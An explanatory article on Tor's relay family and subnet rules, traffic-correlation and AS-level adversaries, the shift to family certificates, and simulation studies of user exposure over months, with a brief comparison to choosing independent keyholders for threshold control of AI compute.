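# Tor relay families, path selection and adversaries that control whole countries or networks, with lessons for choosing AI keyholders

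## How Tor divides trust among relays, and what defeats it

Tor is free software and a network of volunteer-run servers that together hide who is talking to whom on the internet. *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004) described the design when the network had 32 servers on two continents. By May 2026 it had about 10,000 servers, and some 3 million people used it each day, according to *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

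Ordinary encryption hides what a person reads or writes but not the addresses at both ends, which can show that somebody in a given house is in touch with a given clinic or newspaper. A single intermediary could hide this connection by forwarding traffic under its own address, but the user would have to trust whoever ran it. Tor divides that trust among three servers, called relays, so that no single relay handles enough information to link the user to the destination. The protection depends on the three relays not working together and on nobody else being able to make that link by watching them.

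### From first connection to destination

A Tor client (the program on the user's machine) first needs a list of relays, and the software comes with the addresses of some stable servers that can supply one. Nine servers called directory authorities sign this list, known as the consensus, and issue a new one every hour. The Tor Project's *Glossary* describes their operators as trusted individuals. It matters that every client works from the same list, because an attacker who could give one user a private list could fill it with hostile relays.

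Under the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*, the client then chooses the exit (the last relay in the path), followed by the guard (the first relay) and finally the middle relay. These rules also prevent it from using two relays with the same declared operator or neighbouring addresses in one path.

The client builds the path, known as a circuit, one relay at a time. It opens an encrypted connection to the guard and agrees on a secret key with it. The client then tells the guard to extend the circuit to the middle relay, and sends its half of a key exchange that only the middle relay can complete. The guard passes this on, the middle relay answers with the other half, and the client now shares a second key with a server it has never contacted directly. The client repeats these steps through both relays to agree on a third key with the exit.

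To fetch a web page, the client wraps its request in three layers of encryption. The guard removes the first layer and the middle relay removes the second. The exit removes the last, finds an instruction to connect to a named site, and opens an ordinary internet connection to it. Replies return along the same path, with each relay adding a layer that the client then removes. All of this travels between relays in fixed-length cells, which the Tor Project's *Tor specifications* set at 514 bytes in the current protocol.

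The guard's operator can therefore see the user's internet address and the middle relay's address, but not the destination. The middle relay's operator sees only the other two relays. The exit's operator sees the destination but not the user, and can also read the traffic if the site does not encrypt it. Tails, an operating system that sends its traffic through Tor, warns its users of this risk in *Limitations of the Tor network*.

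Clients discard circuits after about ten minutes but keep the same guard for months. The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* explains why. Suppose an attacker runs a fraction f of the relays, and clients pick both ends of every circuit at random. The attacker then holds both ends of f² of all circuits, and a user who builds C circuits will hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f²)^C. An attacker with 5% of the relays holds both ends of only 1 in 400 circuits, but a user who builds 1,000 circuits has about a 92% chance of hitting at least one. With a single fixed guard, 95% of users draw one the attacker doesn't run, and the attacker can't hold both ends of their circuits for as long as they keep it. The other 5% are exposed repeatedly. The Tor Project suggests a guard lifetime of 120 days, with one guard normally in use at a time, and says it chose its suggested values arbitrarily.

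The square in that formula is valid only if the attacker's chance of observing one end of the circuit is independent of its chance of observing the other.

### Why some relays count for more

Tor clients favour relays with more capacity, because an even draw would overload the small ones. Each relay in the consensus has a consensus weight, a score based on its bandwidth. Johnson, Jaggard and Syverson (2023), in *Throwing Your Weight Around*, explain that the score has no units and is meaningful only relative to other relays' scores. A client picks a relay for a given position with probability proportional to b × W, where b is the consensus weight and W is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the position and the type of relay. Between two relays of the same type, the one with twenty times the weight therefore gets about twenty times the circuits. All traffic passes through three positions,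 so the network can carry at most a third of its total bandwidth, and less if one position runs short. Exits are scarce, so W steers relays that could serve in several positions towards the position that is short of bandwidth.

An attacker's share of Tor is thus its relays' share of the total weight, and a few fast servers can give it a larger share than hundreds of slow ones. The authorities therefore do not rely only on the bandwidth that operators report. The Tor Project runs scanners that measure relays from outside, partly because a malicious operator could attract traffic by advertising more bandwidth than its relay has.

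Weighting also makes simple counts misleading. In September 2022 Tor's relays sat in 981 separate networks, such as those of hosting companies and universities. But Gegenhuber, Maier and colleagues (2024) calculated in *An Extended View on Measuring Tor AS-level Adversaries* that the relay selected as an exit would be in one of just five of those networks more than half the time, and the relay selected as a guard would be in one of just six more than half the time.

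### Matching the two ends

Tor's layered encryption does not hide the timing or volume of traffic. Its fixed-length cells disguise the size of each message, but not how many cells pass or when. Suppose Alice opens a news site through Tor. A technician at her internet provider can see her computer send a short burst to a guard relay, receive about 90 kilobytes, sit idle for a second and a half, and receive another 400. Somebody watching the connection between an exit relay in another country and the news site sees nearly the same amounts of data and the same pause, shifted by a fraction of a second. If the two observers are one party, or share their records, they can tell which site Alice is reading without breaking any encryption or identifying her middle relay.

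This is traffic correlation, and Tor's designers acknowledged the weakness from the start. Dingledine and colleagues distinguished an attacker who already suspects that Alice is talking to Bob, and watches both to confirm it, from one who studies traffic patterns to learn where to look. They designed Tor to hinder the second attacker and did not claim it would stop the first. The Tor Project's *Traffic correlation using netflows*, a 2014 blog post, describes confirmation as easy and cites earlier work by the researcher Steven Murdoch, who reached high confidence from one packet in 2,000 on each side.

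Picking one user out of a crowd is much harder, and researchers still disagree about how much harder. The 2014 post was a reply to an experiment with a false-positive rate of about 6%. According to the post, a rate like that would produce about 6,000 wrong matches among 100,000 candidates. In one setting that Hong and colleagues later simulated, an attacker who runs relays observes 13,889 traffic flows on the guard side and 36,300 on the exit side. That makes roughly 504 million possible pairs, of which 352 are real. Their matching method scored 0.96 in a conventional test, on a scale where 1 means finding every match with no false alarms, but 0.53 when true pairs were this rare.

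Another recent method, *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025), found 85% of true matches when half the flows had a partner and 70% when only a tenth did, in both cases while wrongly linking 20% of unrelated flows. That error rate makes it useless for trawling, because it would produce about 100 million false matches among the half-billion pairs in the simulation.

These figures are for a single session, but an attacker can often observe several. If errors were independent between sessions, and something at the far end, such as a login name, tied the sessions together, a 6% false-positive rate would cut 100,000 candidates to about one innocent person after four sessions. Real errors are probably not that independent, but repetition clearly helps the attacker. Creating a traffic pattern instead of waiting for one also helps. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of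 NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)*, tested this on onion services, which are sites that use Tor to hide their own location. They downloaded from a target in controlled bursts, then looked for the bursts in the coarse statistics that internet providers routinely collect, such as packet counts per minute sampled at one packet in a thousand. That was enough to find the service. Anyone already under suspicion should assume that a party observing both ends of a connection can link them. For everyone else, the attack still takes substantial resources and is prone to error.

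### Why low delay makes this hard to prevent

Mix networks, which predate Tor, defend against timing analysis. Each server holds messages back, shuffles them and releases them in a different order, so the timing of incoming messages reveals little about the outgoing ones. This works for email, but the Tor Project says it adds hours of delay, which nobody browsing the web would accept. The delay can also weaken security, because when people abandon a slow system, those who stay have fewer users to hide among.

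Dummy traffic, or padding, is the other obvious tool. Dingledine and colleagues left it out because research and experience suggested that the overhead was impractical, and because even fully padded links remained open to attack. Altering the timing of traffic can slow connections, as a reply beneath the 2014 blog post illustrates. One existing disguise for Tor traffic inserted a random pause, averaging five milliseconds, after each write. Between relays, that would have capped a connection carrying many users' circuits at about 278 kilobytes a second.

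Loopix, a later mix network, eases this trade-off. It combines random delays with cover traffic to resist an observer who can watch the entire network, and *Onion-Routed Multi-Circuit Key Establishment for Quantum-Resilient Sessions* (2026) describes the added delay as small. But cover traffic still uses extra bandwidth. Tor has not taken on that load, so its main defence against correlation is to make it unlikely that any one party is at both ends of a circuit.

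### The networks beneath the relays

An attacker can reach both ends by running relays. It can also get there by carrying the traffic between the relays and everybody else.

The internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), networks that each follow one routing policy, such as an internet provider, a university or a hosting company. Most pairs of ASes have no direct link, so smaller ones pay larger carriers to carry their traffic onward, a service called transit. Neighbouring ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach and through which chain of networks. Each AS then chooses the routes that suit its own business. Neither Alice nor the volunteer who runs her guard controls that choice. Many ASes also exchange traffic at internet exchange points (IXPs), shared facilities where much of it passes through one operator's equipment. A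 single organisation may run several IXPs.

*Holding all the ASes* (2016) gives the condition for an attack at this level. An AS's operator can correlate the traffic if the AS is on a route between the client and the guard and also on a route between the exit and the destination, in either direction. Both directions count because traffic often returns by a different route, and the small acknowledgements that confirm receipt carry enough of the pattern. Moving the middle relay to a friendlier country doesn't help, because neither of these routes passes through it. An AS can also meet the condition without trying to, because of who buys transit from whom.

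A guard run by an association in Lyon and an exit run by a company in Warsaw have different owners, different governments and unrelated addresses, and Tor's rules would accept the pair. But if their hosting firms buy transit from the same carrier, that carrier may handle both Alice's connection to Lyon and the connection from Warsaw to the news site.

Measured routes to guards in Malaysia show this kind of dependence (Wang and Cho, *Who Carries Tor?*, 2026). The guards' hosts include British Telecommunications of the UK, FranTech Solutions of the US and velia.net of Germany, but these hosts relied on the same few transit carriers. One carrier, PCCW Global of Hong Kong, was on an estimated 91% of the paths to those guards in August 2025, weighted by relay bandwidth. A month later its share was 46%, after some of the hosts had lost relay capacity.

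Wang and Cho found that a single Dutch network, SURF, lay on 59% of weighted paths to exits in 2024, after one charity had expanded from fewer than 20 exit relays to more than 300. An attacker also needs to observe the guard side, where no carrier has exceeded 8% since 2023. But these figures are averages over a sample of BGP routes and don't account for where Tor's users live. They could be very inaccurate for Alice, because her own internet provider is on every route she has into Tor, whichever guard she keeps.

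### Keyholders and the same problem

A group that shares control of something valuable faces a similar problem. Suppose the group controls AI compute, the large stocks of specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced models. Under a k-of-n arrangement, the chips run a proposed job only if at least k of the n keyholders, who may be people or organisations, approve it. The number k is called the threshold. Capture means that one party controls at least k keys and can authorise a job alone. Blocking means that one party controls at least n − k + 1 keys and can stop any job. With seven keyholders and a threshold of five, capture takes five keys and blocking takes three. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of keyholders, raising the threshold makes capture harder and blocking easier.

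The appeal of such a scheme depends on the keyholders being compromised independently, the same assumption behind the f² in Tor's guard arithmetic. If each of the seven has an independent one-in-ten chance of falling under an attacker's control, the chance that five or more do so is about 1 in 5,700. But if five of them store their keys with one cloud provider that has the same one-in-ten chance, the risk of capture is at least one in ten, even if the five live in five countries and have never met. An attacker on Tor needs two positions and only has to watch, whereas an attacker on the keyholders needs k of them and has to be able to use their keys.

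## What Tor's family and subnet rules require, and whom they bind

A Tor client can't see who controls a relay. Operators' declarations and relays' internet addresses are the only clues in the directory that relays might share an owner. Tor's rules against using related relays in the same circuit rely on both. But the declarations are voluntary, and anyone with a little money can rent servers with unrelated addresses.

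### How a client picks three relays

Suppose Alice opens a news site. Under the Tor Project's current specification, her client first chooses the exit, the last relay in the circuit. Each exit publishes a policy stating which addresses and ports it will connect to, so the client can rule out those that won't connect to the news site. It also rules out any exit flagged as bad by more than half of the authorities that track bad exits. It then picks one of the remaining exits at random, with probability proportional to bandwidth.

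The guard comes next. Alice's client normally has one already, but must check that it is compatible with the exit it has just drawn. Finally, the client draws a middle relay that is compatible with both. Two relays are incompatible if any of these is true:

- They are the same relay.
- They belong to the same family, which means that they have declared a common operator.
- Their addresses fall in the same block, by default a /16 in IPv4 or a /32 in IPv6.

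The number after the slash is how many leading bits the two addresses have in common. An IPv4 address consists of four eight-bit numbers, so two addresses are in the same /16 if their first two numbers match. A relay at 10.20.7.1 could not share a circuit with one at 10.20.200.9, but it could share one with a relay at 10.21.7.1, even if the two machines were in the same rack. Users can change the block size and define their own families.

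The subnet rule doesn't depend on relay operators honestly declaring which relays they run. An attacker who rents a hundred servers in one /16 can never have two of them on the same circuit. But an address block is a poor guide to ownership. A large hosting company has many blocks, and an attacker can rent from several companies. The rule also keeps apart relays that belong to strangers but are in the same block.

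Some honest operators have still relied on the subnet rule. In February 2026 one group, whose relays all sat within a single block of 256 addresses, stopped publishing its family lists because the rule already kept its relays out of the same circuit. *Happy Families migration status dashboard* (Tor at 1AEO, 2026) reproduces the reply from the Tor Project's network team, which did not recommend the idea and asked the group to make sure its IPv6 addresses were also in one /32.

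### Where the rules don't apply

The biggest exception is for onion services, which hide their own location. A visitor and an onion service meet at a relay the visitor chooses, called the rendezvous point, and each builds its own circuit to it. If the service obeyed the family and subnet rules, a hostile visitor could ask to meet at one relay after another. Whenever the visitor named a relay related to the service's guard, the service would have to refuse or switch guards. After enough requests, the visitor could work out which relays caused this, and so which operator or address block the guard belonged to.

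Circuits for onion services can use relays from the same family or the same /16 subnet at any position, according to the Tor Project's *Path Construction*. These circuits use vanguards, a small set of relays that the client keeps for a while in the second and third positions as well as the first. With so few relays to choose from, strict family and subnet rules could leave the client unable to build any path, for example if all the vanguards for one position belonged to the same family as the rendezvous point.

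The standard Tor program also makes smaller exceptions. It does not apply the restrictions to bridges, which are unlisted entry relays for people whose governments block Tor (Perry 2025, *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti*). Perry, a Tor developer, describes the exemptions as piecemeal responses to particular bugs and attacks.

### Why both relays had to agree

An operator declares a family by listing their other relays in a setting called MyFamily. In 2004, the Tor Project adopted the rule that two relays count as family only if each lists the other. Nick Mathewson, one of Tor's original designers, explained in *Happy Families* (nickm, 2025) that without this rule, an attacker's relay could claim every relay the attacker didn't run as family.

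Tor treats two relays as family only if each lists the other. If a one-sided claim were enough, an attacker with 20 relays could have one of them, an exit, list every honest relay in the network as family. A client that chose this exit would have to avoid all the honest relays, so its guard and middle relays would come from the attacker's other 19, and the attacker would control the whole circuit. Mutual listing prevents this because the honest relays don't list the attacker's exit in return.

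This required a lot of repetition. Each relay in a family of N must list the N − 1 others, which makes N × (N − 1) entries in all. A family of 300 needs 300 × 299 = 89,700 entries. Adding one more relay adds 600 entries, and the operator has to change the settings on all 300 existing machines.

Clients have to download these lists as part of microdescriptors, the short descriptions of each relay that a client needs before it can build circuits. Mathewson (2020) reported in *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)* that family lists took up a little over 55% of the space in microdescriptors when the largest family had around 270 members. By May 2025 they took up about 85%. Because the lists are repetitive, compression reduced their share, but they still made up 32% of the compressed data.

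Some families also grew too large for the rule to cover fully. The authorities limit the length of a relay's description to prevent denial-of-service attacks, and the largest operators could no longer list all their relays in it. They had to split their relays into several smaller families, as Alexander Hansen Færøy of the Tor Project acknowledged in *Upcoming Stabilization of Tor 0.4.9.x*. If an operator splits 600 relays into two lists of 300, a client that knows only these lists will treat them as belonging to two unrelated operators. About half of all pairs of the operator's relays then become eligible to share a circuit, even though the operator has disclosed as much as the software allows.

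Meanwhile the authorities were allowing more relays at each internet address, first two, then four, then eight. In a message titled *support policy vs. actual expectations beyond the end-of-life date*, Tor Project developer hiro (2026) links the change to operators' trouble with the size limits.

### One certificate in place of hundreds of entries

As a remedy, Mathewson (2015) suggested in *Proposal 242* replacing the lists with a cryptographic signature. The Tor Project accepted a revised version, Proposal 321, which dates from 2020.

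The operator creates a family key with a public half, which serves as the family's name, and a secret half, which the operator uses to sign a certificate for each relay's existing identity key. The relay publishes that certificate in its description, which it signs itself, so membership requires both signatures. An attacker can't forge a certificate for a family it doesn't belong to, or force an honest relay to publish a certificate for the attacker's family.

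The authorities check the certificate and add the family's public name to the relay's microdescriptor. A client treats two relays as family if they have a name in common. A family of 300 now needs 300 entries, and an operator who adds another relay has to set up only that relay.

The weak point is the secret key, which the Tor Project's guide tells operators to copy to every relay. A thief who breaks into one machine can therefore add their own relays to the family. Clients would then avoid pairing the thief's relays with the operator's, which is a small version of the fake-family attack. Mathewson thought this was not very serious, since the operator can replace the key. Under the guide's procedure, the operator adds a new key to every relay, leaves both keys in place for a few days while clients learn about the change, and then removes the old one. A more careful operator can keep the secret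 key offline and use it only to sign certificates.

Mathewson also considered having the authorities work out the families from the existing lists and publish a single name for each family. They would have to find every group in which each relay lists all the others. This is called finding the maximal cliques in a graph, and it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. The calculation is manageable for ordinary families, but hostile relays could publish lists designed to make it as slow as possible.

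### How far the migration has got

The first stable version of Tor with family certificates, 0.4.9.5, came out on 12 February 2026 (David Goulet, 2026, release notes, *Tor 0.4.9.5 stable*). Before clients could receive the family names, at least seven of the nine authorities had to support the new directory format. Relays then had to publish certificates, and clients had to upgrade to use them. nusenu (2026), a pseudonymous relay specialist who maintains a popular configuration tool, noted on the operators' mailing list that enough authorities supported the format by 5 March.

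Clients running version 0.4.8 or earlier ignore certificates and use only the lists, so they could put several relays of one large operator on a single circuit, as nusenu warned in April. At the time, about 170 operators with more than one relay were still running 0.4.8.

This led to an argument in June, when nusenu removed MyFamily from the configuration tool on the day support for 0.4.8 ended, reasoning that every supported version could now read certificates. Sebastian Hahn (2026), who runs one of the directory authorities, objected that an old client would keep working after the lists disappeared, and its user would have no sign that it had lost the information it needed to keep an operator's relays apart. Hahn preferred the Tor Project's existing plan, which was to stop old clients from working at all. In July hiro asked nusenu to reverse the change, explaining that the Tor Project did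 not fully understand which old clients people were still using.

ahf (2026) announced in *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* that versions up to 0.4.8 would stop working after 1 September 2026, so that the authorities could remove family lists and an obsolete type of key from the directory. Mathewson had estimated that these two removals would roughly halve what a new client has to download.

At the start of June, 1,598 relays with about 19% of the network's advertised bandwidth were still on the old version, according to Koppen's *PSA*, a notice to relay operators. By September the authorities had excluded old bridges, and one more authority needed to adopt the new requirement before it took effect for relays. The last step is to switch off the lists, which the authorities can do for the whole network because the Tor Project's *Tor network parameters* include separate switches for lists and certificates.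 Both switches are on by default, and the Tor Project does not appear to have announced that operators can stop maintaining their lists.

### Who declares and who doesn't

Certificates make it easy for honest operators to declare a large family but do not constrain dishonest ones. Mathewson wrote in Proposal 321 that listing a family would remain as voluntary as before, and that a hostile operator would gain more by not declaring one than by tampering with the new system.

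An operator therefore has a chance of seeing both ends of a circuit only if its relays serve as both guards and exits, lack a proper family declaration, and are spread over more than one /16. In *tor directory authority enforcement against relays without proper family*, nusenu used these three conditions to compile a public list. An attacker can easily arrange all three, and an honest operator can meet them through carelessness or sheer size. In June 2026, nusenu wrote that the authorities had never acted against relays for lacking a proper family declaration.

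Tor could in principle require everyone who runs a relay to prove their identity, but it doesn't. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016), a paper on attackers who pose as many independent operators, argues that a body that verified identities would become a central point of control, which Tor's design tries to avoid. Volunteers can now set up relays quickly and anonymously, and many of those who care about privacy would leave if they had to identify themselves.

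Verifying operators' identities would also fail to detect some kinds of common control. KABA's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a single intruder was intercepting traffic at 333 exits, around a tenth of the total, after breaking into other people's servers. The operators of those servers could all have declared their families truthfully without revealing the intruder.

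### What the rule achieves among honest operators

Tor's family rule is useful even though it binds only operators who are willing to comply, because other people can exploit an honest operator's relays. Police can seize the machines, a court can order the operator to keep records, and an intruder can copy them. When Tor's developers discussed abolishing families, mo (2013), who operated a large group of relays, argued in *#6676* that larger operators would become more attractive targets if they could end up as both the entry and the exit of a circuit.

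One operator on nusenu's April list had 39 relays, with a 0.21% chance of being chosen as guard and a 2.59% chance of being chosen as exit. If clients ignored families and addresses and picked both ends independently, this operator would hold both ends of about one circuit in 18,000. Because users keep their guards, those circuits would all belong to the roughly one user in 480 who had one of this operator's guards. Over 100 circuits, such a user would have a 93% chance of using one of the operator's exits at least once. The family rule reduces the operator's chance of holding both ends to zero, as long as the operator declares its relays and the client knows about the declaration.

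Declarations also help the Tor Project's network health team look for bad relays and see how much of the network each operator runs. If honest operators routinely declare their families, a group of relays that look alike and have no declaration stands out. A missing declaration proves little, because the operator may simply have forgotten, but investigators can use it to decide where to look. They have caught groups this way that were hiding a common owner. Certificates should make this signal more useful, because operators have less excuse for not declaring a family when it is easy to do.

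Tor's developers have so far kept the rule because of these benefits. When Nusenu (2015), in *#15060*, asked whether families had a future, Mathewson replied that removing them would be premature. Mathewson had already said that the thought of paths with all three relays in one family was scary.

### Could the rule help attackers?

A 2012 ticket proposed abolishing MyFamily because refusing to use two relays of the same honest operator was probably harmful. The worry was that malicious operators wouldn't declare their families honestly, while every honest relay a client ruled out would make it a little more likely to pick a hostile one. cypherpunks (2012), in *#6676*, answered that the setting was still useful.

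A reader of Proposal 242 illustrated this with a network of six relays. An honest operator runs three and declares them as a family, while an attacker runs the other three and declares nothing. A client can use only one honest relay per circuit, so every circuit contains at least two hostile relays. Without the family rule, only half of the possible circuits would.

This helps the attacker less than it may seem to, because the attacker needs both ends of a circuit. If all six relays have equal weight and can serve in any position, a client without the rule picks a hostile exit half the time and then a hostile guard two times out of five, so the attacker holds both ends of one circuit in five. The rule doesn't change that fraction. The attacker has declared no family, so a client that has picked a hostile exit can still pick any of the other relays as its guard. The rule changes only the circuits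 that would have had honest relays at both ends. They now have a hostile relay at one end, which is worse for the user but doesn't let the attacker match the two ends.

In a network of realistic size, the effect is small anyway. If the exit's family runs 5% of guard capacity and the client draws a new guard from the remaining 95%, an attacker with 10% of guard capacity is chosen about 10.5% of the time.

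Perry's case against the rule is stronger, because it concerns what an attacker can learn by watching the client obey it. Perry's Proposal 354 lists six ways the restrictions can leak information about a path. Five can expose a guard or bridge, and one of those five involves the exits a client never uses.

Suppose Alice logs in to a forum through Tor every day, and her guard belongs to an operator who also runs exits with 4% of the network's exit capacity. As long as her client keeps that guard, it can never use those exits. The forum's owner sees which exit each login comes from. A user with an unrelated guard would have a 1.7% chance of avoiding this operator's exits in 100 logins over separate circuits, and about a 0.03% chance in 200. As the logins add up, the owner can infer, without running any relays, that Alice's guard probably belongs to the same family as the missing exits or shares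 an address block with them.

The inference is slower for small families. If the operator had only 0.1% of exit capacity, the forum's owner would need about 4,000 logins to reach the same 1.7%. The owner would also be checking many families at once, and some would be absent by chance. Even so, people who use one account for years give an observer plenty of data.

If the client used a second guard whenever its usual one conflicted with the exit, Alice's internet provider would see her connect to an unfamiliar guard and could infer that she was using an exit related to her usual guard. Any rule that makes the choice of exit depend on the guard, or on where the user lives, can leak information like this.

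An attacker who knows which guard Alice uses can ignore the traffic at all the others, which leaves far fewer chances of a false match. Perry maintains that successful real-world attacks have all depended on this kind of information.

Perry also argues that the restrictions are one-sided, because malicious operators can omit family declarations and spread their relays over several /16s. Serious attackers have good reason to run relays, since a relay sees each circuit separately, while an internet provider usually sees many circuits mixed in one encrypted connection. In Perry's view, the rules weaken users' protection against guard discovery to provide a defence that attackers can evade.

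### What Perry would put in its place

Under Proposal 354, the client would choose its exit and guard without considering families or subnets. It would apply those restrictions only when choosing the middle relay, which could not share a family or subnet with the exit. The client would still reject circuits that used the same relay twice in a row, or that went to a second relay and straight back to the first.

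One honest operator could then run both the guard and the exit of a circuit, but never all three relays. Perry wants to protect users if an operator records too much about the circuits through its relays and those records leak. If a different operator runs the middle relay, nobody could trace the whole path from one operator's records.

Despite that protection, an attacker with timing records from both the guard and the exit can still try to match them directly, without knowing anything about the middle relay. The proposal would thus give up the current rule's main benefit, that an honest operator under pressure can hand over records from only one end of a circuit. Whether that is worth it depends on how often authorities or intruders obtain such records from honest operators, compared with how often attackers discover guards by watching which relays a client avoids, and Perry doesn't estimate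 either frequency.

Perry mentions that Tor could keep more of the restrictions by, for example, making sure that a client's main guards come from different families, but says such measures would make the standard program even more complex. In the longer term, Perry expects the authorities to stop approving the same relay as both guard and exit, and to group guards into sets of three to five by family and network. These changes might allow Tor to bring some restrictions back.

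Perry published *Proposal 354* on 20 February 2025 and invited comments until 2 April. It would apply only to Arti, the Tor Project's rewrite of its software in the Rust programming language. The proposal's status is still "Open". In late November 2026 the specification still carried a note from February 2025 that the developers were revisiting these trade-offs.

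## Simulations of users over months of Tor use

The traditional estimate of an attacker's chance of seeing both ends of a circuit is c²/n², where c is the number of hostile relays and n is the total number of relays. Tor clients favour fast relays, so *Users Get Routed*, a 2013 paper by Johnson, Wacek and colleagues, called guard and exit bandwidth a more accurate measure of an attacker's resources than a count of relays. An attacker with 5% of guard bandwidth and 5% of exit bandwidth sees both ends of 0.25% of circuits.

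That average is a poor guide to Alice's risk over six months, because she keeps her guards while her exits change. If she uses Tor for eight hours a day and changes circuit every ten minutes, she draws 48 exits a day. She is at risk only if she has a hostile guard, but if she does, she has about a 91% chance of also using one of the attacker's exits on the first day. Her risk over months is therefore close to the chance that at least one of the guards she draws is hostile. This chance is 1 − (1 − g)^m, where g is the attacker's share of guard capacity and m is the number of guards she draws. The attacker's share of exit capacity hardly affects her risk over months.

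### Replaying Tor's history

Johnson and colleagues built the Tor Path Simulator (TorPS) to measure how long a user can expect to go before the first exposed connection, meaning one where the attacker sees both ends. TorPS steps through the Tor Project's archive of past relay lists and gives a simulated client the relays that a real client would have had at that time. It then applies the rules of the Tor version in use then, including bandwidth weighting, exit policies, guard rotation, and the family and subnet rules. Each run produces one possible history of a client over several months.

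The researchers ran 50,000 or 100,000 simulated histories for each experiment and counted how many ended in the user being compromised, and when. They calculated less than a 0.5% chance that sampling error had moved any of their curves by more than one percentage point, so any larger error would almost certainly come from the assumptions.

The simulated clients replay, on a fixed timetable, 20-minute sessions that the researchers recorded on the real Tor network. The "typical" user has five sessions a day of Gmail, Google Calendar, Facebook and web searches, making 2,632 connections a week. A second user stays on one IRC chat server during weekday working hours and makes only 135 connections a week. A third downloads a file over BitTorrent on weekend nights and makes 6,768. The last two users follow the typical user's timetable but send everything to a single port, the number that identifies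 which service on a server a connection is for. One uses port 443, for encrypted web pages, and exits with 93% of exit bandwidth accept connections to it. The other uses port 6523, for a shared text editor, which exits with only 20% of the bandwidth accept.

### An attacker with two relays

The simulated relay operator contributes 100 MiB/s, about 4% of Tor's bandwidth at the time and less than each of the three largest declared families. It runs one guard and one exit. The researchers tried five ways of dividing the bandwidth between the two relays, and the operator compromised the most users when the guard got five times as much as the exit.

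In all five user models, more than 80% of clients had at least one exposed connection within six months, and the median time to the first was under 70 days. The median client took 50 to 60 days to choose the hostile guard but less than two and a half days to choose the hostile exit. Depending on the model, the median client sent between 0.25% and 1.5% of its connections through both hostile relays. For two relays out of roughly 3,000, the c²/n² formula predicts about one circuit in 2.25 million.

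The guard formula comes much closer. Clients then used three guards at once and replaced each after 30 to 60 days, so they chose about 14 guards in six months. *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)*, a 2014 proposal by Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues for changing Tor's guards, puts the attacker's share of guard capacity at about 10%. The chance of choosing at least one of the attacker's guards in 14 draws is therefore 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%. Clients also had to replace guards that went offline, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

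How long users stayed on Tor affected their risk more than what they did there. Few exits accept BitTorrent's ports, so the median BitTorrent user reached the hostile exit within six hours, but the attacker still had to wait until that user also chose the hostile guard. The attacker's spending on bandwidth mattered more than users' activity. Doubling the bandwidth to 200 MiB/s roughly halved the wait, and half of typical users then had an exposed connection within 30 days. With 10 MiB/s, the attacker had less than a 10% chance of catching a given user in six months.

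Choosing guards before the attacker arrived gave users little protection. When the hostile relays joined two months into the simulation, they still caught nearly 70% of typical users in the remaining four months, because clients kept replacing their guards.

A user's own internet provider already sees the guard side of the connection, so it needs only a view of the exit side, which is the quicker of the two to get.

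### Attackers that carry the traffic

To model attackers who run networks, Johnson and colleagues built a map of 44,605 ASes and 305,381 links from BGP records and route measurements, and inferred the likely route for every simulated connection. They placed clients in the five networks, four German and one Italian, that had the most Tor users outside China according to an earlier study. The histories covered January to March 2013.

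For each location and type of user, the simulated attacker was the AS that could see both ends of the most connections, excluding the user's own provider and the destination's network. The results therefore describe the best-placed outsider, and a randomly chosen carrier would do much worse.

The risk depended heavily on the user's location. In the worst of the five networks, a single AS saw both ends of at least one connection within the first day for 46% of typical users, 65% of IRC users and 76% of BitTorrent users. Within three months, it had done so for more than 98% of each group. In the best location, a single AS did so within three months for 44% of typical users and 38% of BitTorrent users. IRC users were more exposed there, and an AS had seen both ends of a connection for half of them within 44 days.

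This may seem odd, because IRC users were among the least active in the simulation. The researchers' explanation is that an attacker who runs a network has fewer routes to cover when a user keeps visiting a single destination. If the attacker already watches the route to the chat server, it only needs the user to pick a guard whose route it also watches. An attacker who runs relays benefits instead from frequent use and unusual ports.

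Most of the exposure happened early. The number of newly exposed users fell steeply soon after the start and stayed low until the clients began to replace their guards after 30 days. A client's route to a given guard rarely changes, so an AS on that route can expose the client once it also appears on the exit side. An AS that isn't on the route to any of the client's guards usually can't do so until the client picks a new guard.

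Even in the best location, giving the attacker a second AS raised the number of clients exposed within 30 days by 122% for typical users, 156% for BitTorrent users and 66% for IRC users. The median time before a typical user was exposed fell from more than three months to one day. Each AS alone can link only the circuits it sees at both ends, but together the two can also link circuits where one sees the guard side and the other sees the exit side.

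### One owner, several exchange points

The same thing happens when two facilities have one owner. Johnson and colleagues first treated each internet exchange point as a separate attacker. They then compared descriptions of the exchanges with company websites, identified 19 organisations that together ran 90 exchanges, and repeated the analysis with each organisation as a single attacker.

In the best location, the strongest single exchange caught 3.7% of typical users within 30 days, while the strongest organisation caught 12.4%. The second calculation used the same relays, routes and users, and differed only in grouping the exchanges by who ran them.

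A simplified example shows why ownership can matter this much. Suppose a company runs four exchanges, each carrying 5% of guard-side connections and 5% of exit-side connections, with no overlap between exchanges. If the two sides are independent, each exchange carries both ends of 0.25% of circuits, or 1% across all four. But the company can observe 20% of connections on each side, so it can observe both ends of 4% of circuits. Checking the exchanges one by one would miss three-quarters of those circuits.

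The size of the effect depends on where the exchanges are. For BitTorrent users in one of the German networks, the exchange operator DE-CIX could link about 0.1% of connections, and its Frankfurt exchange alone could link about the same share, so its other sites evidently added little. In the worst location, exchanges and organisations also performed similarly, probably because one exchange was already on the users' path to their guards.

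The organisation figure may be too low, because the researchers treated any exchange whose owner they couldn't identify as independent. They also considered companies that ran several exchanges, but not any ASes those companies owned, or governments that could compel several companies at once.

### What the figures leave out

The simulated attacker always matches the two ends of a connection correctly, so the percentages measure opportunities to identify users rather than successful identifications. They are most realistic for a user the attacker already suspects. The simulations also count a single exposed connection as a failure, even if it was a routine web search.

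Other choices make the figures too low. The attacker only watches traffic and doesn't alter it, disable honest relays or break into servers. The simulations also leave out the user's provider and the destination's network, each of which is sure to see one end of the connection.

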